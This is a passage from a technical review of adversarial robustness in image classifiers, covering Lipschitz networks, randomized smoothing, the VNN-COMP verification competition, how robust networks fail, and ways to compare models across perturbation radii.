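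Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value. The easy estimate multiplies the layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a change give $L = 1{,}024$, and the same scores then certify a radius of only 0.0002. The method is useful only for networks built so that each layer has a constant of 1, usually by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it. Some developers add a training penalty for straying from orthogonality, which leaves the constant only approximately known. Others compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) moves the weights along the set of orthogonal matrices during training, and scales this approach to two billion parameters.

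A constant of 1 is not enough by itself because the scores may be close together, so training also has to reward a gap of at least $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$.

Hu and colleagues report these certified accuracies. The CIFAR networks also trained on generated images.

| Dataset | Clean | l2 36/255 | l2 72/255 | l2 108/255 | l2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
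| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1.0 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself and can amplify a change without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This is a handicap on ImageNet, where a large vision transformer achieved the best robustness results measured by attacks.

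### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to get a certificate from any classifier, whatever its architecture. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the image, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change within an l2 radius of

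$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. All the other classes together have probability $1 - p_A$, so replacing $p_B$ with that gives the simpler and slightly more cautious $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

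The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Of all the classifiers that answer A on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After the move, its probability of answering A is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

For the worst-case classifier, a perturbation of size 0.3 reduces the top class's probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and one of size 0.64 reduces it to 0.5, where a majority is no longer guaranteed. Every other classifier loses less, so the radius can be certified without looking inside the network.

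The certifier can't compute $p_A$ exactly, so it estimates it from $n$ noisy copies of the image and uses a lower confidence limit. Even if the classifier gives all $n$ copies the same label, $p_A$ could be slightly below 1. At an error rate of $\alpha$, the limit is then $\alpha^{1/n}$, the value of $p$ at which $p^n = \alpha$. This caps the radius however robust the classifier is. The table uses $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

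| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on the probability | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million adds only 0.26. At the usual 100,000 copies, a model smoothed with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ cannot be certified at a radius above 0.95, so its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 will be listed as zero. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to classify. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise's standard deviation is half the distance from black to white.

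The vote also requires more than ten times as many queries per image as AutoAttack needed in the tests by Scionis and colleagues. The certificate is only probabilistic. With an error rate of 0.001 per image, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates.

### Which radii became standard, and why they are small

| Method | Norm | Customary radii |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | l-infinity | 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 1/255 on Tiny-ImageNet |
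| Lipschitz networks | l2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255, sometimes 255/255 |
| Randomized smoothing | l2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and above |

Certification papers take the l-infinity radius of 8/255 from the attack benchmark and also use 2/255, which is small enough for proofs to succeed on most images. Precedent seems to be the main reason for the l2 values. Hu and colleagues use 36/255 on ImageNet because it is common for Lipschitz methods and 1.0 because it is common for smoothing. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) also reports results at multiples of 36/255, and at 255/255. The number 36 may have started as a conversion from l-infinity. Multiplying 2/255 by $\sqrt{1024/\pi}$, a rough equal-volume factor for an image of 1,024 pixels, gives 36.1/255. The smoothing radii are round numbers close to the noise levels that Cohen and colleagues used.

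An l2 perturbation of size 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit file. The attack benchmark's l2 radius of 0.5 is 3.5 times as large, and the usual ImageNet radius of 3.0 is 21 times as large.

Certified radii are small because methods can certify few images at larger ones. In verification, a larger radius means more splits and looser bounds. In a Lipschitz network, the required gap between scores grows in proportion to the radius, and in smoothing the vote must become nearly unanimous. Developers choose radii at which their methods still certify a useful share of images, which is sensible for comparing certifiers but doesn't show how far a real attacker would go.

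Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently lead in l2, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). An l2 certificate also gives an l-infinity certificate, at a radius 55.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10. The 55.8% accuracy that Hu and colleagues certified at an l2 radius of 108/255 therefore also holds at an l-infinity radius of 1.95/255. That accuracy is about ten points below the 66.04% that verification reaches at 2/255. Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 this way would take an l2 radius of 1.74, and smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ reaches that only if the top class gets 99.975% of the vote.

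### VNN-COMP

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property specifies an image, a radius and the class that must score highest within that radius. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid adversarial example. It gets nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong result. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

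*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, many of them about aircraft, power grids or databases. The table lists the six main ones on standard image classification. All six were used again in 2026, and the last column gives that year's result for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | How the organisers of each benchmark chose images and radii | Proved / broken / total, 2026 |
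|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two networks | 100 random images each, without those that simple linear bounds can prove | 127 / 33 / 200 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one network | 200 random images, with a similar filter | 139 / 38 / 200 |
| ViT, two small transformers on CIFAR-10 | 1/255, without images that simple bounds prove or a long PGD attack breaks | 123 / 0 / 200 |
| VGGNet16 on ImageNet, 138 million weights | changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 / 0 / 18 |
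| Traffic signs, three networks with binary weights | three images each at five radii, from 1 to 15, apparently out of 255 | 0 / 36 / 45 |
| CORA, nine small networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | short time limits, to reward speed | 25 / 127 / 180 |

None of these rates is a certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the 127 proofs out of 200 are for images on which a simpler method had already failed, so the networks' certified accuracy on an unfiltered test set could be quite different. A benchmark introduced in 2026 used 60 images across the six networks in this section's first table, deliberately including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60.

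α,β-CROWN won both years, with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points in 2025 and 2,344.0 of 2,400 in 2026. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, scored 2,278.6. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8.

Verifiers are programs, and bugs can make them report false proofs. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and received ten penalties elsewhere, so its perfect score may well be an error. A false proof would go unnoticed on the ViT benchmark because its designers had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, is designed to catch false proofs by including adversarial examples that PGD rarely finds. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it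 and α,β-CROWN received one.

Rounding also causes trouble. In 2025 the organisers found adversarial examples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another. Since 2026, a claimed example has to lie exactly inside the ball. If the example misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example cannot disprove another tool's proof. Eventually, the organisers want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

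### Beside the attack-based scores

| CIFAR-10 setting | Certified network (clean / certified) | Best attack-tested network (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | 57.19% / 35.49% | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| l2, certified at 108/255 (0.42), attacked at 0.5 | 92.7% / 55.8% | 95.54% / 84.97% |

The l2 row favors the certified network because its radius is smaller. In l-infinity, the best certified accuracy in the competition's table at 2/255 is 66.04%, lower than the attack-tested leader's score at 8/255.

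Loose proofs explain very little of the gap at 8/255. The verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided, so the certified network's robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The certified network is a much worse classifier. It misclassifies 43% of clean images, against 6% for the attack-tested leader, because training for provable bounds restricts what the network can learn and because the provable networks are small. In l2 the two clean accuracies are within three points of each other, so the gap must come from Lipschitz networks being less robust, their certificates being loose, or both. Attacking the same network at the same radius would show how much each contributes.

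The attack-based figure could also be too high, but the evidence in l-infinity suggests an error of about half a point for adversarially trained networks, far too little to explain the 38-point gap.

### Is lp certification worth the effort?

The usual argument for certification is that it ends the cycle in which one group publishes a defence and another breaks it. Mangal and colleagues make this argument and add that nobody has shown a fundamental conflict between accuracy, robustness and provability. Progress in Lipschitz networks gives that point some support. On CIFAR-10 without generated data, the larger LipNeXt model reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, up from 81.6% and 70.6% for the best earlier network. A deployed system can also certify its prediction on each new image without a label, and pass images with a small certified radius to a person. A leaderboard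 score is an average over a test set, so it can't identify which new images need that check.

Critics point out that a proof about an lp ball doesn't settle whether real attackers stay inside the ball or whether every picture in it keeps its class. Certification also takes a lot of computation. Kaulen, who proposed the 2026 benchmark of hard instances, warns that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

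The value of a certificate depends largely on how reliable the attacks are. For ordinary adversarially trained networks in l-infinity, a certificate would remove about half a point of uncertainty, but getting one currently means giving up some 38 points of robust accuracy. That is a poor trade for anyone choosing a classifier at 8/255. Certificates are much more worthwhile where attacks have been unreliable, as with defences that hide gradients or add noise, and where an operator needs a guarantee for a particular image. Smoothing suits the noisy defences particularly well because its proof relies on the same noise that makes them hard to attack.

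An image altered by at most 2/255 is less likely to have changed class than one altered by up to 8/255, so the label certified at the smaller radius is probably still correct. But an attacker who can edit the file has no reason to stay within 2/255.

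## Recognising violations of local consistency

A robustness score counts the images on which a classifier failed. For each of those images, the attack also produces an altered picture, a wrong label and the size of the perturbation. These records differ greatly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and they give some idea of why each kind fails.

### Splitting the errors

An image fails the test if the classifier gets the original wrong, or if it gets the original right and gives another answer somewhere in the ball. With robust accuracy, the two kinds of error add up to 1:

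$$\underbrace{1 - \text{clean accuracy}}_{\text{clean errors}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}}_{\text{inconsistency errors}} \;+\; \text{robust accuracy} \;=\; 1$$

Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, it misclassifies 640 before any attack, AutoAttack changes its answer on 1,832, and it stays correct on the other 7,528. The standardly trained network on RobustBench, a 28-layer convolutional WideResNet-28-10, has 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. It misclassifies only 522 images before any attack, but AutoAttack changes its answer on the other 9,478.

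The same subtraction for the other tracks, with the AutoAttack leader of each, gives these shares:

| Network | Clean errors | Inconsistency errors | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, leader | 6.40% | 18.32% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, standard | 5.22% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, leader | 4.49% | 8.23% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255, leader | 24.87% | 30.35% | 44.78% |
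| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, leader | 21.20% | 16.68% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, standard | 23.48% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

On ImageNet, the top-ranked model makes more clean errors than inconsistency errors. Even if no perturbation within the ball changed a correct prediction, its robust accuracy would be only 78.80%.

The number of inconsistency errors found depends on the strength of the attack. Using the lower robust accuracy published for the CIFAR-10 leader, 73.10%, adds another 218 images to the count. In some inconsistency errors, the altered image no longer shows its original class, so the classifier may be right to change its answer.

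A leaderboard doesn't show whether the network's prediction also changes within the ball for the 640 images it misclassifies. Going by AutoAttack, local consistency therefore fails for between 18.32% and 24.72% of images. An evaluator can narrow this range by attacking those 640 images with the network's own prediction in place of the correct label.

### What the altered images look like

A perturbation of 8/255 is hard to see on the image itself, so it helps to draw it separately, as the picture

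$$0.5 + \frac{\delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

In this picture, mid-grey means no change, black means the largest allowed decrease and white the largest allowed increase.

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction of an attack. It looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed recognisable features, such as edges, for adversarially trained ones. They then ran PGD at eight times the training radius on CIFAR-10 and fifty times on Restricted ImageNet. The images that fooled ordinary networks still looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those that fooled adversarially trained networks often looked like another class. Blending an original with its altered version in steps gave a smooth and plausible change from one class to the other.

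These 2018 pictures are selected examples, and nobody counted how many people saw the new class. The later experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo measured this on ImageNet and confirmed the contrast. The horse that turned into a dog at 8/255 shows that a new class can appear even at the usual radius.

Mouton and colleagues found a similar contrast on a CT slice of a right kidney when they mapped which pixels most affected the scores of two networks, one robust and one ordinary. The robust network's map highlighted the relevant anatomy before and after an attack. The ordinary network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly when the attack changed its answer.

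### Which classes swap

Adversarially trained networks tend to make the same few errors under attack. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 17 such CIFAR-10 networks separately at test time. All 17 were right on the same 3,319 images and wrong on the same 2,471. Their average accuracy under the attack was about 56%. If their errors had been independent, each group would have contained less than one image on average.

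Under attack, the networks still classified most planes, cars, ships, trucks and horses correctly, but misclassified most birds, cats, deer and dogs. They also confused pairs of classes in both directions, such as cats and dogs, or cars and trucks. Other confused pairs, such as planes and ships, or deer and frogs, have little in common except the background, so the networks may still rely on colour and setting.

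Images that always failed and images that never did differ even before an attack. For each original image, Schwinn and colleagues computed the gradient of every class's score and measured how closely the gradients pointed in the same direction. For most of the networks, the average differed clearly between the two groups. An evaluator could use this as a warning sign that takes little compute, but would still need to run the attack.

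*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of one architecture under 20-step PGD at 8/255. On the adversarially trained version, the attack moved images between the six animal classes much more easily than from animals to vehicles, and this pattern was weaker on the ordinary network. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same grouping on STL-10, another ten-class photo dataset, where dogs almost never became trucks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it found roughly symmetric confusions.

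Errors are also spread unevenly across ImageNet's classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) examined five architectures trained against l2 perturbations of size 3.0 and reported that accuracy usually varies more between classes in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. Average robust accuracy can therefore hide classes on which the network nearly always fails.

Confusion tables list only the errors that an attack found, and an untargeted attack tends towards the wrong class that is easiest to reach. A cat image that was misclassified as a dog might also be misclassified as a frog under another perturbation within the same ball. Schwinn and colleagues argue that this narrow focus makes untargeted attacks less successful, which is also why AutoAttack tries several target classes.

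### Confidence on the way to the altered image

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer. Measuring it along the straight line from the original image to the altered one,

$$x_t = x + t\,\delta, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

shows where the answer changes and how abruptly. Suppose there are only two classes and the gap between their scores shrinks evenly along the line. On a steep network the gap runs from 8 to −8, and on a shallow one from 1.5 to −0.3. The probability of the correct class is then as follows:

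| Position t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep network | 99.97% | 98.2% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Shallow network | 82% | 74% | 65% | 54% | 43% |

If the full perturbation has size 8/255, the steep network's prediction changes at 4/255 and the shallow network's at 6.7/255. Each figure is an upper bound on the minimum distance, because a smaller perturbation in another direction may also change the prediction. At the full perturbation, the steep network's confidence in the wrong class is close to 1, so a rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would not catch this error.

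Real networks broadly follow this pattern. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared many CIFAR-10 networks with and without robust training. The networks without it were highly overconfident, and their average confidence fluctuated heavily under attack. The robust networks were less overconfident, and their average confidence barely changed.

Lower confidence isn't necessarily accurate. Apart from four unusual cases, the networks that Schwinn and colleagues studied had an average confidence of 0.666. Robust CIFAR-10 networks of that period typically classified 83% to 90% of clean images correctly, so they were probably underconfident on those images. Confidence should therefore be recalibrated for each network before it is used to detect violations.

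### How far away the nearest error is

The minimum distance says how badly consistency fails on a single image. Following Scionis and colleagues, write $d(x)$ for the size of the smallest perturbation that leads to a wrong answer. A clean error has $d(x) = 0$, and robust accuracy at any radius is the share of images further than that from an error:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : d(x_i) > \varepsilon\,\}$$

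The distribution of $d$ over the test set therefore gives the full split between the two kinds of error. Clean errors have $d = 0$, inconsistency errors have $d$ between zero and the radius, and the remaining images have $d$ greater than the radius.

Attacks give an upper bound on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, and verifiers give a lower bound. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured the "critical epsilon", the largest radius at which a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct. They searched a grid of 200 l-infinity radii from 0.001 to 0.399, narrowing the range by running two queries at a time, at one third and two thirds of what remained. Each image took an average of about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time, even though the networks were small.

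For 12 ordinary MNIST networks, the method worked well. Bosman and colleagues used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, and kept those that each network classified correctly. In 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. If $e^{\mu}$ is the median distance and $\sigma$ the spread of the logarithms, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct at radius $\varepsilon$ is then

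$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\mu - \ln \varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

If the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.05 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the share of images with no adversarial example within the radius is 92% at 0.025, 50% at 0.05 and 8% at 0.1. The mean distance would be 13% above the median because a few images tolerate much larger perturbations than the rest, so the mean can make a network look more robust than it is on a typical image. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) gives means and standard deviations of the smallest successful l2 attack for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A low percentile would be a useful addition.

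The log-normal shape is a weak basis for predictions about other networks. With at most 100 images per network, a statistical test can easily miss a departure from it. Bosman and colleagues adversarially trained two of the networks in two ways each, and none of the four resulting networks fitted the shape on test images. Adversarial training raised the distances across the whole set of images, including those that were already hard to attack.

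The method mostly failed on CIFAR-10. For one fully connected network trained with PGD, the verifier settled no queries for 62% of the images. For the remaining images, the gap between the largest proved radius and the nearest known adversarial example averaged 0.023, nearly three quarters of the 8/255 radius customary in benchmarks. The bounds were tighter for an ordinary residual network. For some of its images, the verifier could not prove safety even at the smallest step of 1/255, and the average gap was about one step. This suggests that those images change class at a small fraction of the customary radius.

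Adversarially trained networks fail at larger perturbations than standard ones. Their accuracy normally falls steadily as the radius grows, though, so some images must fail at small perturbations too.

An image that is close to an error on one network may not be close to an error on another. Across pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the rank correlation between images' distances to an error (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For one pair it was 0.13. The 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks were far more alike in which images they failed on, perhaps because similar training leaves them with similar features.

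### How fast the scores change

Yang and colleagues measured how steep a network is around its test images. For each image, they searched the ball for the point where the scores change most relative to the size of the perturbation, and averaged the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|f(x_i) - f(x')\|_1}{\|x_i - x'\|_\infty}$$

This measure estimates the local Lipschitz constant, and lower values mean a smoother network. The perturbation radius was 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet. The robust accuracies below come from ten-step PGD. Gradient regularisation penalises steep gradients during training. TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

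| Training | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 Lipschitz estimate | Restricted ImageNet robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 425.71 | 7.89% | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient regularisation | 21.32% | 28.53 | 62.14% | 886.75 |
| Adversarial training | 43.51% | 26.23 | 82.25% | 287.97 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 43.66% | 28.01 | 79.90% | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 48.58% | 13.05 | 82.13% | 200.90 |

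Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 2, so the scores must change by at least 2 in total before the prediction can change. If the scores changed by at most 425.71 per unit of perturbation, the prediction would be guaranteed to stay the same only up to a radius of 2/425.71 = 0.0047, or 1.2/255. At a maximum rate of 26.23, it would stay the same throughout the ball of radius 0.031. These estimates don't certify robustness, because each is an average over images and a ten-step search can miss the steepest point.

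Networks with steeper scores are usually less robust, but robustness also depends on how far the correct class's score is ahead of the others. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produce about equally steep networks, but one has half the robust accuracy of the other. Scaling up all the scores increases the steepness estimate without changing the predicted class, so the estimate is more useful for following one network through training than for ranking networks whose scores have different scales.

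### Explanations from geometry

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to near-linear scores, which add up thousands of tiny changes. This suggests images with more pixels should be easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested the role of dimension by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. It found evidence that adversarial examples depend on the number of dimensions, but the data violated key assumptions of the existing geometric theories. It concluded that high-dimensional geometry may not be a sufficient explanation.

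A simple calculation also shows that pixel count can't be the whole cause. If each pixel becomes a block of 49 identical pixels, and each copy keeps the original pixel's weight in a linear classifier, a perturbation of a given l-infinity size can shift the score 49 times as far. The score is also 49 times as large, provided the constant term is multiplied by 49 too, so the minimum l-infinity distance to the decision boundary stays the same.

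You also can't tell fragile networks from robust ones by whether their loss rises linearly with the radius. A well-trained robust network's loss rises almost linearly, only less steeply than a fragile one's, and networks that suffer catastrophic overfitting are fragile although their loss is far from linear.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews competing explanations of adversarial examples. One of them, boundary tilting, attributes adversarial examples to the angle of the decision boundary. Suppose every image has two values and the classes sit at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A classifier that uses only the first value has its boundary at an l2 distance of 1 from each class. A classifier that uses the first value plus ten times the second also classifies every image correctly, but its boundary is only about 0.1 away. The second value never varies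 in the data, so ordinary training does little to correct the tilt.

Another account holds that real photographs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that networks fail because attacks push images off that surface into regions that training never covered. According to the review, this can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the surface too. The review proposes that the set of images a network assigns to a given class extends in far too many directions, so some part of it lies close to almost any picture.

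### Features that people don't see

The geometry of the decision boundary doesn't explain why training puts it there. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues had already built a toy problem around the same idea and tested the idea on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to the weakest ones. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier.

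This account explains why the perturbations look like noise and why an image that fools one network often fools another, since networks trained on the same data learn the same faint patterns.

Mouton and colleagues applied a method from Ilyas and colleagues to medical images in 2026. They trained a network on each of five datasets and picked a random target class for each training image the network classified correctly. They then perturbed the image by at most 4/255 until the network predicted the target class, and trained a new network on the altered images with the target classes as labels. To a specialist, this training set would look like ordinary scans with random labels.

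If the perturbations are meaningless, the new network should learn nothing useful. But on unaltered test images, it had a balanced accuracy of 59.24% for tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. It did better than chance on all five datasets, and did so again when Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

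The result is strong evidence that ordinary networks use predictive but fragile patterns, and weaker evidence that people can't see any of them, because a perturbation of 4/255 could also contain a faint copy of an ordinary visible feature. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and a pattern that is invisible at that size might be recognisable in a full-size scan.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links non-robust features to superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so a small change to one disturbs others. The paper argues that adversarial training reduces this overlap by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. In an artificial dataset whose features were labelled robust or non-robust in advance, the network dropped all the non-robust features and no others. Real photographs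 have no such labels, so the experiment can't show that their features divide as cleanly.

### Why robust training leaves errors behind

In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training ends with 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, so there are no inconsistency errors left. Real networks keep many. The measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest one reason, since they include training images as well as test images. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network splits as follows under ten-step PGD:

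| Images | Clean errors | Inconsistency errors | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.16% | 6.39% | 93.45% |
| Test | 16.49% | 40.00% | 43.51% |

Much of the network's local consistency around its training images did not carry over to new images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, helped in some cases. With TRADES at β = 6, it cut the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised test robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%. It did not help plain adversarial training, where test robust accuracy fell from 43.51% to 43.07%.

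The difference was only 8.23 points for adversarial training on Restricted ImageNet, where the radius was about a sixth as large. Overfitting may also partly explain why recent top-ranked models are trained on millions of generated images, which give a network many more places to learn consistency.

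## Comparing models across radii and norms

A leaderboard ranks classifiers by their robust accuracy at one radius in one norm. Two networks with the same score can differ greatly in robust accuracy at a slightly larger radius or in another norm, and reaching that score may have reduced their clean accuracy by different amounts.

### The robustness curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) introduced a plot that shows a model's robustness at every radius instead of just one. The original version plots the share of errors, while most later work plots robust accuracy. The robust accuracy curve starts at clean accuracy and drops by one image's share of the test set each time the radius reaches the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify another image.

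Suppose a test set has ten images, and the minimum distances for two networks, in units of 1/255, are these:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Network B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 |

Counting the images whose distance exceeds each radius gives the two curves:

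| Radius | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 9/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Network B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

Network A leads by ten points at 8/255 but trails by twenty at 9/255. Training can produce a curve like A's if it makes the network robust just past the benchmark's radius and no further. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* shows a possible case, in which the curves of two networks trained at a radius of 0.1, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, bend at about that radius. It also proves that for any two disjoint sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second.

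The same work tested small CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each. These are their robust accuracies in l-infinity:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for l1 and l-infinity together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

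The adversarially trained network goes from first to last across the three radii. It is last by only one point, but it also goes from five points ahead of the robust-loss network to 19 points behind it. All three radii are reasonable, since papers typically test CIFAR-10 networks at 10/255 or less.

### How far rankings move

Scionis and colleagues looked for such changes in their 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. Because the attacks in their pool search for the minimum distance, one run per image yields the whole curve. Some attacks shrink the radius when the current image fools the network and widen it when it doesn't. Each attack ran for 500 steps. The researchers also aimed each attack at the nine most likely wrong classes in turn and, where the method allowed, restarted it from five random points.

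They then ranked the networks by AutoAttack at ten radii. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places somewhere in that range, and under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. These counts cover the whole range of radii, so they give little information about how much a ranking changes close to the customary radius.

Some rankings reverse beyond the customary radius, even when the lead at that radius is large. At an l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one l-infinity-trained network keeps 70.3% accuracy and a network trained on three norms keeps 58.9%, but the second network is more accurate at larger radii. On ImageNet, one network has 54.1% accuracy at 4/255 and another has 45.3%, but the second is again more accurate at larger radii.

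### One number for a whole curve

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) as a ranking that doesn't require anyone to pick a radius. For each image, they take the largest minimum distance that any network in the pool achieves. These distances form the curve of an imaginary best network, which they call the defence frontier. The index of a network $f$ divides the area under its curve by the area under the frontier:

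$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{def}}} \rho_{\text{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\sum_i d(x_i; f)}{\sum_i \max_{g} d(x_i; g)}$$

Here $\rho$ is robust accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\text{def}}$ is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, and $g$ ranges over all networks in the pool. The two forms are equal because each image adds $1/n$ to the curve at every radius below its minimum distance, so the area under the curve is the average minimum distance.

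In the example, that average is 6.8 for network A, 7.5 for network B and 8.9 for the frontier. The index is 76% for A and 84% for B, so B ranks higher even though A leads at every radius up to 8/255.

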